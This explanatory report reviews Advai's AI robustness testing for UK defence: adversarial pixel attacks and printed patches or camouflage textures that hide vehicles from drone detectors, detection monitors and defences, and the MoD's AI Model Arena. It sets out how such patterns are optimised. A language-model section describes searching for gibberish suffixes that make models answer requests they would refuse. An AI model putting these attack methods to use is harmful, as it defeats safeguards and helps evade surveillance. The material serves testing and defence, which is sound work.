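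The result of a digital attack is more useful for deciding who may have access to the images than for setting limits on when the drone can fly. A commander can keep the drone on the ground in thick fog, but cannot check the value of ε before take-off. To change every pixel, an opponent would need the access to the video that Kirtley had on stage, so the army should protect the link between camera and model. Printed patterns require a separate test. Advai told its security client to secure the AI's "physical container" to keep the data and analyses confidential, which would also make a white-box attack harder.

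The finished statement might restrict the drone's model to vans seen in daylight, from 100 to 300 metres, in fog up to a setting of 15, and note that it has no protection against altered video. The statement should also include the model's version because, according to Advai's OECD entry, the model needs a new assessment whenever it changes or new data arrives.

### Warning that conditions have changed

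A boundary is useful only if someone notices when the drone crosses it. Advai recommended "scope modelling" to its security client so that the system could recognise situations outside its range. In *Grant to 'Determine Real World AI Trustworthiness and Robustness'*, Carruthers (2023) says that the company's tools create early-warning systems for natural and adversarial problems, but does not explain how.

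The detector's own confidence scores are a poor warning of failure, because in thick fog it may find no vans at all and so give no scores to check. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, therefore built a monitor that checks the picture instead of the detector's output. They attached a small network to a detector and trained it to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with the same damage, such as blur or noise, get similar lists whatever they show. The average list from clean pictures is the reference point, and the monitor gives a warning when a new picture's list is too far from it.

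Becker and colleagues measured how often the monitor ranks a random damaged picture as further from the reference than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With one detector, YOLOv10-m, the monitor scored 88.6 per cent for the mildest simulated damage and 97.1 for the worst. The best measure based on the detectors' confidence scored only 77.7 for the worst damage. In real bad weather, the monitor's scores ranged from 64 to 97. For heavy snow in one set of road pictures, it scored only 72, even after training on simulated weather.

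Somebody still has to choose the threshold distance beyond which the system flags a picture. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of clear pictures, a camera that sends ten pictures a second will cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, and the operator will soon ignore the alarms. A new camera may also need a new threshold.

A correct warning means only that the picture is unusual. The detector may still find every van in a slightly blurred picture. It may also miss an unfamiliar make of van on a clear day, when nothing about the image quality would trigger the monitor. Becker and colleagues did not design the monitor to catch such changes in content, and they tested it on damage such as blur, noise and compression, not on deliberate attacks.

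In its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, Advai tried a different way of spotting attacks. It ran the detector on each picture twice, before and after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Compression leaves an ordinary picture much the same but tends to destroy an attacker's tiny changes, so a large difference between the two results suggests tampering. Carruthers reports that this was highly effective, and that removing the suspicious pictures improved the detectors' scores on the rest. On a live drone, though, removing a picture leaves a moment with no detections. Carruthers also warns that the method may be less effective against attackers who do not use gradients. An attacker who knows about the compression can also try to design around it.

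### What changes for language models

Digital Marketplace also lists evaluation of large language models among Advai's services. Much of the test is the same for these models. The tester states what the model will be used for, chooses a set of prompts, measures how well the model normally performs on them and then makes the prompts harder. A natural test might add spelling mistakes or ask the same question in several ways.

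Language models are harder to attack than vision models because, as Carruthers (2023) says in *Securing the Future of LLMs*, pixels offer almost endless variations. A computer can make a pixel 1 per cent brighter but can't change the word "van" by 1 per cent. This means ε has no obvious equivalent for text, and PGD cannot simply step from one word to the next.

Advai looks for suffixes, strings of apparently meaningless characters that a user adds to a request. The right suffix can make a model answer a question it would normally refuse. In a typical search, a program swaps characters or fragments of words, keeps the swaps that make the forbidden answer more likely, and repeats. Carruthers says that finding such a suffix is "not that difficult" with enough computing power and know-how. A person would notice the gibberish at once, but most chatbots answer prompts without anyone reading them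 first.

The answers are also harder to mark. A detector has either found the van or missed it, but a person or another model has to judge whether a paragraph is harmful. Advai focuses especially on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training by how well they match human preferences. If a reward model gives high marks to bad answers, training will produce more of them. Carruthers expects reward models to outnumber the base language models, because many companies will take the same open model and train it to their own preferences. Each new reward model would need its own test.

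Advai uses the results to build guardrails, which restrict what a language model may say, and to write guidelines for its use, which serve as an operating boundary. Customers can also run any language model through a library of Advai's own tests, although the company does not publish the tests or any success rates. Advai concedes in its *Robustness Assurance Framework for Guardrail Implementation in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that it cannot guarantee fully effective guardrails, and says they "simply skew the risk calculation in favour of deploying" the model. A customer still deciding whether to deploy might want a test that could also provide evidence against deployment.

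Advai says on its language-model page that it has optimised attacks across several models, which lets it carry out "one shot" attacks on unrelated systems. The "one shot" attack on computer vision that Dstl bought in 2022 may have worked the same way, prepared on models Advai could study for use on a model it had never seen. But the company may use the phrase differently for images and text.

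## How do printed patterns fool an object detector, and what did Advai develop with Dstl?

An attacker who cannot tamper with a drone's video can still print a pattern and attach it to the thing he wants to hide. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) counts this as an advantage of patches. But the change cannot be subtle, because a change of 1 per cent per pixel would probably be lost in printing and filming. A patch therefore changes one area of the picture as much as necessary and leaves the rest alone.

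### How a computer designs the pattern

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a method for hiding a person from YOLOv2, a popular object detector, with a patterned cardboard plate about 40 centimetres square. Later researchers have adapted the method for cars. YOLOv2 gives each box it proposes a score for each kind of object and an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. The software normally discards boxes that score below a threshold, so if the pattern lowers the objectness score enough, the detector doesn't report the person.

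The search starts from random colours. A computer pastes the pattern onto the people in a large set of photographs, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to work out how each pixel of the pattern should change to lower the score. It makes those changes and starts again. With one extra term for appearance, the goal is to find a pattern P that will

minimise E[ S(x, P, t) ] + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P) + γ · D(P, C)

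Here x is a photograph, and t is a random choice of size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise for the pasted pattern. S is the detector's highest objectness score anywhere in the resulting picture, and E is the average over all the photographs and random choices. Without the average, the search could produce a pattern that works from only one angle. Suppose one pattern gives a score of 0.05 in one view and 0.9 in two others, while a second pattern gives 0.35 in all three. The averages are 0.62 and 0.35, so the search favours the second pattern.

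The other terms are penalties. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur. D measures how different the pattern looks from a chosen one, C, such as an army truck's paint scheme. This is a simple way to keep the pattern from attracting people's attention, though Thys and colleagues did not use an appearance term. The weights α, β and γ set how much each penalty counts.

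Getting the weights wrong can weaken the attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the smoothness penalty for a pattern meant to hide cars from above. With no penalty, the pattern cut the objectness score by 33 per cent on average. A light penalty raised the cut to 81 per cent, but the heaviest reduced it to 47 per cent because the pattern had smoothed out into almost a single colour. The light penalty presumably helped, even though it gave the search an extra goal, by steering it away from speckle that works only on the training pictures.

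Thys and colleagues also compared the effects of attacking different scores. They used YOLOv2's own boxes as the right answers for their test pictures, so its recall without a patch was 100 per cent by definition. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87 per cent. A patch designed to lower only the "person" score reduced it to 78 per cent, and one designed to lower only the objectness score reduced it to 26 per cent. Another patch, designed to lower both scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

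### From pasted pictures to parked cars

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017 to attack classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the patch could work in any scene and in many positions, and that its designers could choose which wrong label the classifier gave. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, credits Liu and colleagues with extending the idea to detectors. Their patch could be placed anywhere in a picture and make the detector miss everything in it.

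Most printed attacks on detectors before Thys and colleagues' had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People are harder to hide with a single pattern because they vary in shape, clothes and pose. Thys and colleagues say their printed patch worked "quite well" on video, but they give no count. The 26 per cent figure comes from photographs into which software had pasted the patch, and even there the patch tended to fail when it was away from the centre of the body.

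Du and colleagues tested the method outdoors on real cars. Earlier patches for aerial pictures had been tested only digitally, and earlier work on vehicles had used simulators or toy cars. Du and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead pictures, designed patterns with white-box access to it, and printed them on coated paper. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around a parking space so that a driver only had to pull in.

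They filmed three cars, from a building at a height of 40 metres (the side street) and from a drone at 60 metres (the car park). This is how much of its original objectness score, in per cent, each car kept on average:

| Car and place | Roof sheet, moving | Roof sheet, still in sun | Roof sheet, still in shade | Ground strips, still in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street | 34.3 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 42.9 |
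| White, side street | 28.6 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 74.8 |
| Grey, car park | – | 50.9 | – | – |
| White, car park | – | 74.6 | – | – |
| Blue, car park | – | – | 20.8 | – |

The gaps are combinations that Du and colleagues did not try, because flights needed aviation approval and staff. They give the overall range of reductions as 25 to 85 per cent, although the largest of these averages is 80 per cent.

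A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car. Du and colleagues use 0.5 as the detection threshold, and cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patches. If the white car started at 0.9 and kept 74.6 per cent of that, it still scored 0.67, and the detector would usually have found it. In the side street, the roof sheets lowered the scores far more and would have hidden both cars much of the time.

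Du and colleagues also had the advantage of designing the patterns using pictures of the same street and car park where they tested them. An army that has to move its trucks may not be able to do this.

These results also call for caution because covering a car's roof with anything makes the car harder to detect. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the objectness by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park. They did not test a printed random pattern outdoors. Woo and Lee ran a similar digital test on the street pictures (their outdoor figures are those of Du and colleagues) and also reported mAP. Their detector scored 56.2 without a patch, 20.0 with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0 with an optimised one, so most of the fall came from covering the roof.

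Digital results can mislead. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the strips on the ground were the strongest design, cutting objectness by 85.5 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the roof sheet. In the street, they did worse than the roof sheet on both cars. A roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view, but Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips, or a shift in viewpoint, spoil an attack that depends on the car's surroundings.

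Both teams conclude that training the pattern on simulated weather does not help it work outdoors. In all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, patterns trained with simulated rain, snow and fog reduced the objectness score by less than patterns trained without them. Measured by mAP, however, the weather-trained patterns did more damage in all six. The attack was designed to lower the objectness score, but mAP is closer to what a drone operator would notice, so the question seems open.

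### When the attacker cannot see inside the model

All these patterns came from white-box attacks. An attacker without white-box access has two main options, which Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) define in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*.

An attacker can develop a pattern by querying the model. He shows it a picture containing the pattern, notes the score, changes the pattern slightly and keeps the change if the score falls. If the model returns only labels, he learns less from each attempt, but the search can still work. Either way, he needs the model's output for every query. A tester can get this from a supplier's sealed product, but people beneath an enemy's drone can't see what it has detected.

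Alternatively, the attacker can design the pattern on a substitute model, as Gupta and Passerone did with their pixel attack. If the pattern also fools the target, researchers say that the attack transfers. This can happen because detectors trained on similar pictures rely on some of the same visual cues. The attack is often weaker on the target, however, because the search for a pattern also exploits quirks in the substitute's parameters that the target may not share. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a completely different structure. According to Du and colleagues, even the step from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3 weakened attacks of this kind, partly because the newer version is better at detecting small objects.

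Patches sometimes lose little of their effect on models other than the one used to design them. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas designed patches for drone pictures that had a success rate of up to 80 per cent on the original model. The best rates on other models were 75 and 78 per cent. These are digital results, and each figure is the best case, so typical performance may have fallen by more.

An attacker can also design one pattern against several substitute models at once. In the formula, S then becomes an average over models as well as pictures. This makes the pattern less likely to depend on a quirk of one model, just as averaging over angles makes it less likely to depend on a single view.

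### Whole vehicles, at small scale

A camera at the wrong angle may barely capture a flat patch on a vehicle. Suryanto and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, argue for covering the whole surface with an adversarial texture instead, which works better from all directions. A texture is like a patch wrapped over a three-dimensional shape, and the designer usually tests it on a virtual car before printing it.

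*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) gives the clearest recent success rates for a physical test. The researchers designed a texture in CARLA, a driving simulator, printed it on matt film and wrapped it round a 1:18 scale model. They photographed the model from different angles and distances and in different surroundings. The attack succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against detectors built on convolutional networks, the older kind of vision model, 70.6 per cent against newer ones built on transformers, and 65.7 per cent against a third group.

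The attack failed about three times in ten on a model car small enough to hold. It succeeded less often than in the simulator, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. In the simulator, a texture designed for one SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus, which would matter to an army with a mixed fleet.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes a texture designed using only YOLOv3 and tested on other detectors as black boxes, including Faster R-CNN and DETR. In CARLA, the virtual camera circled the car in two-degree steps at eight angles of elevation, for a total of 1,440 views. The highest angle was 60 degrees, so no view was from directly overhead. The physical version was a printed pattern on 1:24 scale models of an Audi, which would be about 20 centimetres long.

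*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes how researchers made more natural-looking camouflage and projected it onto small models fixed to a whiteboard. They photographed the models with a phone and ran Faster R-CNN on the pictures. They first checked that re-photographing ordinary pictures barely changed the detector's confidence, the sort of control that Du and colleagues' outdoor test lacked. The camouflage clearly lowered the detector's confidence, but the indoor test could not reproduce outdoor conditions such as mud, glare or rain on a curved bonnet.

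These newer methods are more sophisticated than Du and colleagues' sheets of paper, but their physical tests are less like battlefield conditions. Du and colleagues filmed real cars outdoors from a realistic height.

### What Advai has claimed

Advai's project with Dstl began with printable patches. Sully told DASA that the company could make an object "disappear entirely" from a detector's output or take on a completely different label. In a second phase, directly with Dstl, Advai set out to "significantly advance the concept of adversarial patterns", in DASA's words. Sully speaks of "textures" when he describes this phase, which suggests a move from flat patches to whole surfaces, although he may be using the word loosely. He says Advai can create a texture with either white-box or black-box access, and can make it look like an existing pattern so that it is not "visually-jarring".

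Other researchers have published work of each kind. White-box patterns for vehicles are well established. *Patch of Invisibility*, a preprint, describes a natural-looking physical patch designed by attacking a detector directly as a black box, without needing its parameters. So the kinds of things Sully claims are plausible, and it would be a little surprising if a specialist company could not do them to some extent.

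Advai has not published how well its patterns work. DASA's case study does not specify the detector, the camera height or a success rate. It also does not explain whether "blackbox" means querying the target or transferring a pattern from a substitute, which matters a great deal for use against an enemy. There is also no published measure of how closely the altered trucks resemble ordinary ones. One test would be to show soldiers photographs of both and ask them to pick out the altered trucks, but neither Advai nor Dstl has published results from such a test.

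Philippe Bergna joined Advai as a researcher in September 2022. In *3D Adversarial Camouflage*, a page on his website, he describes designing vehicle textures at Advai that detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN would miss but that still looked like military camouflage. The team tested for different camera resolutions, heights and projections. On another page, Bergna says he worked with the Ministry of Defence on 3D adversarial patches. This is probably the Dstl project, since the subject and dates fit, but he does not name Dstl.

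Bergna claims that the project achieved the "highest recorded" physical attack of its kind, and says that a non-disclosure agreement covers the details. In the main picture on the page, a detector finds the plain version of a vehicle and the version in ordinary camouflage, but misses the version in Advai's camouflage. He presents the picture as a visualisation of the project's goal, so it is not a test result.

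In his CV, Bergna puts the evasion rate at 95 per cent. That is well above the 66 to 73 per cent in the 2026 scale-model test, but the figures can't be compared without knowing what Advai counted, which could have been photographs of a full-size truck in a field or simulated views tested against the model used for the design. Bergna also credits the camouflage with winning "multimillion-pound" ministry contracts. The two Dstl contracts with published prices total far less than that, so any such sum must come from work whose value is not public or from the later framework award.

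### Testing a detector and hiding from one

If a pattern hides a van from the army's own drone, a tester can retrain the model before an enemy finds the weakness. A commander can also put the pattern on a truck to hide it from an enemy's drone. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which covers vehicles seen from above, names military camouflage as a possible advantage of such attacks, and Bergna says 3D textures could help people avoid being targeted in war.

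Imitating existing camouflage also seems more useful for hiding than for testing, since a tester who only wants to know whether a detector can fail can use any pattern, however ugly. But a careful tester might want a discreet pattern, because a real opponent would try to avoid using a garish sheet on a truck roof that a person checking the video would notice. The claimed resemblance to camouflage therefore doesn't show whether Dstl wanted the patterns for hiding or for testing.

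Camouflage is much harder to get right than a test. A tester may have white-box access and needs to find only one failure worth fixing. A commander usually has to guess which detector the enemy uses, and the pattern has to work nearly all the time. Suppose the pattern hides a truck in 95 per cent of video frames. A drone filming at 25 frames a second records 1,500 frames in a minute, and the detector finds the truck in 75 of them. Software that needs only one detection will raise an alarm almost at once, but if it needs ten in a row it may never raise one, depending on how the 75 are spread out.

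The camouflage may not last either. The enemy can switch detectors with a software update, and the army would then have to repaint its trucks. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* says that designers of adversarial textures often ignore how anyone would produce such complex patterns on a real vehicle. Mud and a few months of sun would also alter the colours.

An enemy who gets a camouflage pattern can train his detector on it, so Dstl has a reason to keep a good one secret, even from suppliers whose detectors might have the same weakness. A pattern meant only for testing is more useful if the army can share it with suppliers.

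### Defences against patches

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add attacked pictures, with the right labels, to the training data, so that the detector has to learn to find the van despite the pattern. *PBCAT* (Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for physical attacks, including both small patches and textures that cover an object. Woo and Lee recommend training on patterns both on the vehicle and around it, since these disturb different cues. The difficulty is that an opponent may come up with a pattern unlike any in the training set.

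Other defences clean up the picture before the detector processes it. Woo and Lee cite a method by Jing and colleagues that finds and removes patches without knowing how the attacker made them. This would suit a buyer who cannot retrain a supplier's sealed model. But finding the patch is not enough, because cutting a printed sheet out of a picture of a van also cuts out most of the van's roof.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences. Woo and Lee conclude from this work that accuracy in locating patches may be a poor guide to protection, and that testers should also measure whether the detector finds the object again. Zheng and colleagues also looked at adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the pattern to get past it. They left attacks printed on clothes or cars to future work,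 so their comparison does not cover the case that Dstl paid Advai to study.

JPEG compression, which Carruthers recommends against pixel attacks, probably would not help much against printed patterns, because the smoothness penalty already pushes them towards bold shapes that work without fine detail.

A bold pattern can also reveal the attacker, though. IQT, an American non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, found that patches may fool overhead detectors but are easy to spot. A defender could therefore run a second model that looks for patches, and an operator might take a detected patch as a sign that somebody is hiding something. Advai's textures would make this defence harder if they pass for ordinary camouflage, so a published measure of how well they do so would be useful.

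Video offers another check, because a truck that appears, vanishes and reappears while the drone hovers is suspicious even if each frame looks normal. Woo and Lee suggest looking for such inconsistencies but did not test the idea. This check would probably do little against a pattern that hides the truck in every frame.

In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude that no single defence for image classifiers can deal with every attack, and say that earlier surveys paid much less attention to object detectors. Defenders can combine methods or add a different kind of sensor. A thermal camera, for example, would barely register printed colours but would pick up a warm engine. However, the survey also lists five physical attacks on infrared detectors of people, including one that uses light bulbs.

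## What does the Defence AI Model Arena test?

The AI Model Arena grew out of a trial for the Royal Navy. According to the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry of Defence "first conducted independent side-by-side testing of AI models from multiple suppliers" during the Navy's work with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE). The ministry does not appear to have named the suppliers, the task the models were tested on, or the winner, if there was one.

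The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) has published accounts of two similar projects that are separate from this trial. *Proving the value of the Royal Navy’s AI roadmap* covers work by Mind Foundry, Frazer-Nash and Roke on debris in helicopter oil and on signals that could reveal drones. That work explored what AI might do for the Navy and did not compare finished models. *ACE Annual Review 2024-25* (2025) describes a project closer in method to this trial, in which several suppliers used real historical data to try to merge overlapping radar and ship-transponder readings into a single track for each vessel. But the customer was the Joint Maritime Security Centre, and ACE does not mention Advai.

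The vessel-tracking trial shows that a side-by-side test can be useful without producing a winner. ACE concluded that no single product would suit the centre, but the centre finished the trial with a full statement of what it needed to buy. The Navy may have learned something similar, or it may only have ranked the models.

*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), an article on Advai's website, says that the company adapted the Navy platform to make the Arena. The best evidence for the Arena would therefore be how the models that did well in the Navy's comparison performed at sea, but nobody seems to have published that.

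### From a military problem to a leaderboard

Fawcett complains that under the old way of buying AI, officials reviewed complicated systems manually, one at a time, after seeing slick demonstrations backed by little performance data. They then paid for slow pilots that often left them unsure whether to go ahead. The Arena is meant to let officials watch every supplier's model attempt the same job before they spend much money.

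A defence user first defines a use case, a particular job in a realistic setting. Fawcett gives object detection and information retrieval as examples. Advai works with the user to design tests that provide the evidence needed for a purchase. For the van-spotting drone, they might agree on the flying heights, the weather and the number of false alarms an operator can tolerate.

Suppliers then submit trained models through a common application programming interface (API), a fixed set of rules for exchanging data between programs. Every detector, for example, might have to accept pictures and return boxes in the same format. Advai runs identical tests on every model and shows the scores on a secure dashboard with live leaderboards. Suppliers also get feedback on their models' weaknesses.

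A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway (*UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers*, 2025) that suppliers would all get the same problem and be "assessed, automatically, against the same criteria". According to DSEI Gateway, the data would be either open-source training data or ministry data. If the test pictures are public, many of the models may already have trained on them, which would inflate their scores. Ministry pictures are safer, as long as no supplier has seen them in an earlier contract.

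The common API leaves open how much access Advai has to each model. A supplier might give Advai a copy of its model, which would allow white-box attacks, or keep the model on its own computers and only let Advai query it. If Advai attacked some models with white-box access and others without it, the second group would probably look more secure than it was. Giving Advai the same access to every model would solve this, but neither Advai nor the ministry appears to have said what access the Arena requires.

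The Defence AI Centre describes the platform as "vendor-neutral". Advai's business is testing AI, so it should have no entry to favour. But it also sells stress tests to AI developers, and some of those developers may want to enter. A developer that had already paid Advai to test its model would know better than its rivals what to expect from the tests. The ministry could require Advai to declare such customers, but there is no public sign of a rule either way.

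### Four categories or three

The ministry says the Arena assesses models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, using defence requirements such as JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI. It does not define the four terms in its announcement. Fawcett lists only three categories and defines each with a short question. The last column of this table applies them to the van detector:

| Category | Fawcett's definition | A possible test |
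|---|---|---|
| Performance | Not on his list | Share of vans found in ordinary pictures |
| Reliability | Consistent behaviour in normal or expected conditions | Similar results from one clear day to the next |
| Robustness | Consistent behaviour in edge conditions | Results in thick fog or low sun |
| Security | Consistent behaviour in adversarial conditions | Results on altered video or patterned roofs |

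The missing category, performance, matters because all three of Fawcett's definitions are about consistency. A detector that misses half of all vans in every kind of weather is consistent but useless. The omission is probably loose writing, since Fawcett includes performance elsewhere in the same article. Advai may treat performance as the score and the other three categories as the conditions in which it measures that score. That would be sensible, but a supplier would want to confirm it before entering.

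Advai also uses "robustness" more narrowly here than most researchers do, since Fawcett puts deliberate changes to a model's inputs under security. His use of "security" is narrow too if it covers only those changes, because a military buyer would also worry about somebody stealing the model or tampering with its training data. A test that only feeds pictures to a finished detector would reveal little about either.

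Neither Fawcett nor the ministry explains how the categories combine into a ranking. With a separate leaderboard for each category, customers could decide for themselves how much vulnerability to attack matters, whereas a single overall score would depend on the weights Advai and the user had chosen.

### Claims about speed and cost

Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate "up to 20 times more models, in half the time" for less than the cost of a traditional pilot. That would be up to 40 times as many models a month, each for less than a twentieth of the price. He does not say what kind of pilot he means. If it tested one model with soldiers for six months, the comparison would be a little unfair, because such a pilot would produce evidence that the Arena doesn't.

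The ministry says the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once. This is computationally plausible, since running another detector on a stored set of pictures takes little processing. Agreeing on the use case and labelling the pictures probably takes much longer, but that work needs doing only once for all the suppliers, so the Arena could save a lot of time per model. It would save much less on a use case with only three entries.

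Both claims date from November 2025, before the Arena opened. The Defence AI Centre was aiming for March 2026, and *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, confirms that the Arena went live that month. Neither Advai nor the ministry seems to have published the cost or duration of a completed competition since then, so both claims are still forecasts.

### The drone-swarm competition

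The clearest public example of the Arena in use is a competition that opened in September 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice*, the aim is to develop computer vision for autonomous drones that work over land as part of a swarm, a group of drones coordinated by software. The sponsor is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, a ministry team that tries to get AI to the armed forces quickly. The ministry wants suppliers whose models do well at military object detection and who will keep improving them with users. It says it will judge suppliers on how their models perform "rather than on written proposals alone".

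The ministry calls these dates indicative:

| Stage | Dates | What suppliers do |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 9 September 2026 | Hear about the use case, the first dataset and the scoring |
| Stage 1 | 16 September to 11 October | Show what their models can do in the Arena |
| Stage 2 | 14 to 30 October | Work with military users on more representative data |
| Stage 3 | Early 2027 | Develop models rapidly and show that they suit further joint work |

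To take part, a supplier must register on both the Arena and the Commercial X Dynamic Market, a list of suppliers eligible for this kind of contract. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the tender on a commercial tracking site, gives a value of £2.5 million and a closing date of 15 September. The ministry's own summary gives neither figure. The date fits the timetable, but the value is less certain.

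Only two full days separate stages 1 and 2. That is enough time to choose the successful suppliers if the Arena scores models automatically, but far too little for experts to review dozens of models by hand. Stage 2 lasts 17 days, in which a team could retrain a detector on new pictures and correct some obvious failures but would struggle to build a new detector.

The data is supposed to become more realistic in stage 2, when suppliers work with "increasingly representative data". The ministry also promises them feedback from live exercises. The ministry's summary does not describe the pictures, so it is unclear whether the stage 1 set contains real drone footage, how many vehicles appear in it, or whether any of them are camouflaged. The summary repeatedly mentions model performance but never robustness or security. The tests may still cover both, since both are part of the Arena's design.

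By early December 2026, five weeks after stage 2 was due to end, the ministry did not appear to have published a shortlist, scores or winners. This is not surprising, since the evaluation was only due to begin at the end of October and stage 3 is planned for 2027. On 2 December the Cabinet Office announced a contract for Arondite as part of efforts led by Taskforce RAID. The money came from the £180 million Sovereign AI procurement programme, and the announcement does not connect the contract with the Arena.

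### A separate competition for Ukrainian data

Taskforce RAID is also running a competition for access to battlefield data from Ukraine. It is easy to confuse with the Arena because both concern AI for drone swarms and they opened within weeks of each other. In *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, the Ministry of Defence invites companies to propose, through a submission portal, how they would use the data, and says it will choose up to 12 of them within weeks. The two competitions look separate, because the ministry does not mention the Arena and asks for proposals where the Arena would ask for a working model. A company could presumably enter both.

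The Ukrainian platform, Avengers Labs, holds daylight and thermal pictures from drones. The ministry counts more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery and infantry. The Ukrainian news report *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (LB.ua, 2026) gives a figure of more than 5 million labelled frames. These figures are compatible because one frame can contain several objects.

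British companies will have to pass Ukrainian export controls before they train and test their models inside the platform. They will not have direct access to the pictures or permission to download them. Under those rules, Advai could not copy the pictures into the Arena as test data without a separate agreement with Ukraine. Otherwise, it would have to run its tests inside Avengers Labs.

The Ukrainian data could still affect the Arena indirectly. A company that has trained on it may do better in later drone competitions than one that hasn't, even though the Arena gives both the same test. LB.ua reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the platform and that three of the resulting products are in use on the battlefield. This advantage is not a problem if the ministry only wants the best detector, but it is in tension with the "level playing field" that the ministry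 promises smaller suppliers, at least for those that do not get one of the 12 places.

### How luck can pick the winner

A leaderboard has a winner even when all the models are equally good. Suppose 100 suppliers each enter a model that is right on 80 per cent of pictures in the long run. Advai scores each model on 1,000 pictures, and the models make their errors independently. On average a model gets 800 pictures right, but some will have better luck than others. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores, is

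√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 83 per cent. The model in last place scores about 77. An official looking at the leaderboard would see a gap of six points between two models that are equally good.

Luck can also hide a better model. Suppose one of the 100 models is truly 82 per cent accurate and the other 99 are still at 80. With 1,000 pictures, the better model comes top only about one time in five and reaches the top ten about six times in ten. With 4,000 pictures, it reaches the top ten about 97 times in 100. A competition that advances only a few suppliers therefore needs a large test set, or it will often eliminate the supplier with the best model.

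Luck should raise the winner's score less in the Arena than in this example, because all the models are given the same test. Their errors will be correlated, since a van half-hidden by a hedge is hard for almost any detector and a van alone in a car park is easy. Suppose all 100 models get the same 700 of the 1,000 pictures right, fail on another 100, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 200. Every model is still 80 per cent accurate, but luck now affects only 200 pictures, and the winner scores about 81.8 per cent instead of 83.

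Using the same pictures makes the ranking fairer, but it does not make the scores more accurate. If the test set contains too many vans in car parks, every model will score too high. That would be a serious problem for an official who will reject any detector that finds fewer than 90 per cent of vans, though it would matter little to one who only wants to know which model is best.

Neighbouring frames of drone video are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a van in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If 1,000 frames come from 100 short clips of ten frames each, they may contain little more information than 100 separate pictures. With 100 pictures and independent errors, the best of 100 equally accurate models would score nearly 90 per cent. The number of different scenes in the Arena's test set therefore matters more than the number of frames, and Advai has published neither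 figure.

The usual remedy is to test the top-scoring models again on new pictures. On average, a model that is truly 80 per cent accurate but reached 83 by luck will then score 80, while one that is truly 82 per cent accurate will score 82. The final ranking should use only the new scores, because the old ones include any luck that helped a model onto the shortlist.

New pictures also protect against models being tuned to the test. Fawcett says the leaderboards are live, and the ministry wants suppliers to improve their models in response to feedback. If a supplier can enter ten slightly different versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, it gets ten chances at a lucky score. Ten suppliers could produce 100 scores this way without cheating, as many as in the example above. If each supplier then builds its next version from its highest scorer, the models will gradually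 fit the quirks of the test pictures.

Advai could limit the number of entries, or show scores on one set of pictures during the competition and base the final ranking on another. It could also keep its feedback general, such as saying that a detector does badly in low sun, which would help the supplier build a better one. A list of the pictures the detector got wrong would mostly help the supplier pass the test. No public rules seem to cover these points.

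The drone-swarm competition could easily include a proper retest. The stage 2 pictures are meant to be closer to real conditions, so a good score on them would be worth more than one in stage 1. But suppliers will be developing their models with that data, so the ministry would need to hold back some scenes from them. Fresh test data is expensive because somebody has to fly the drones and label what they film.

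### Is this benchmarking?

The Arena tests a model in a realistic mission, with incomplete data, changing conditions and an opponent trying to deceive it, and shows how and where the model fails. Fawcett calls this scenario-based evaluation and says the Arena is not a form of benchmarking. He argues that a traditional benchmark compares models on a narrow, fixed set of data, and that developers can train a model to do well on it without making the model dependable.

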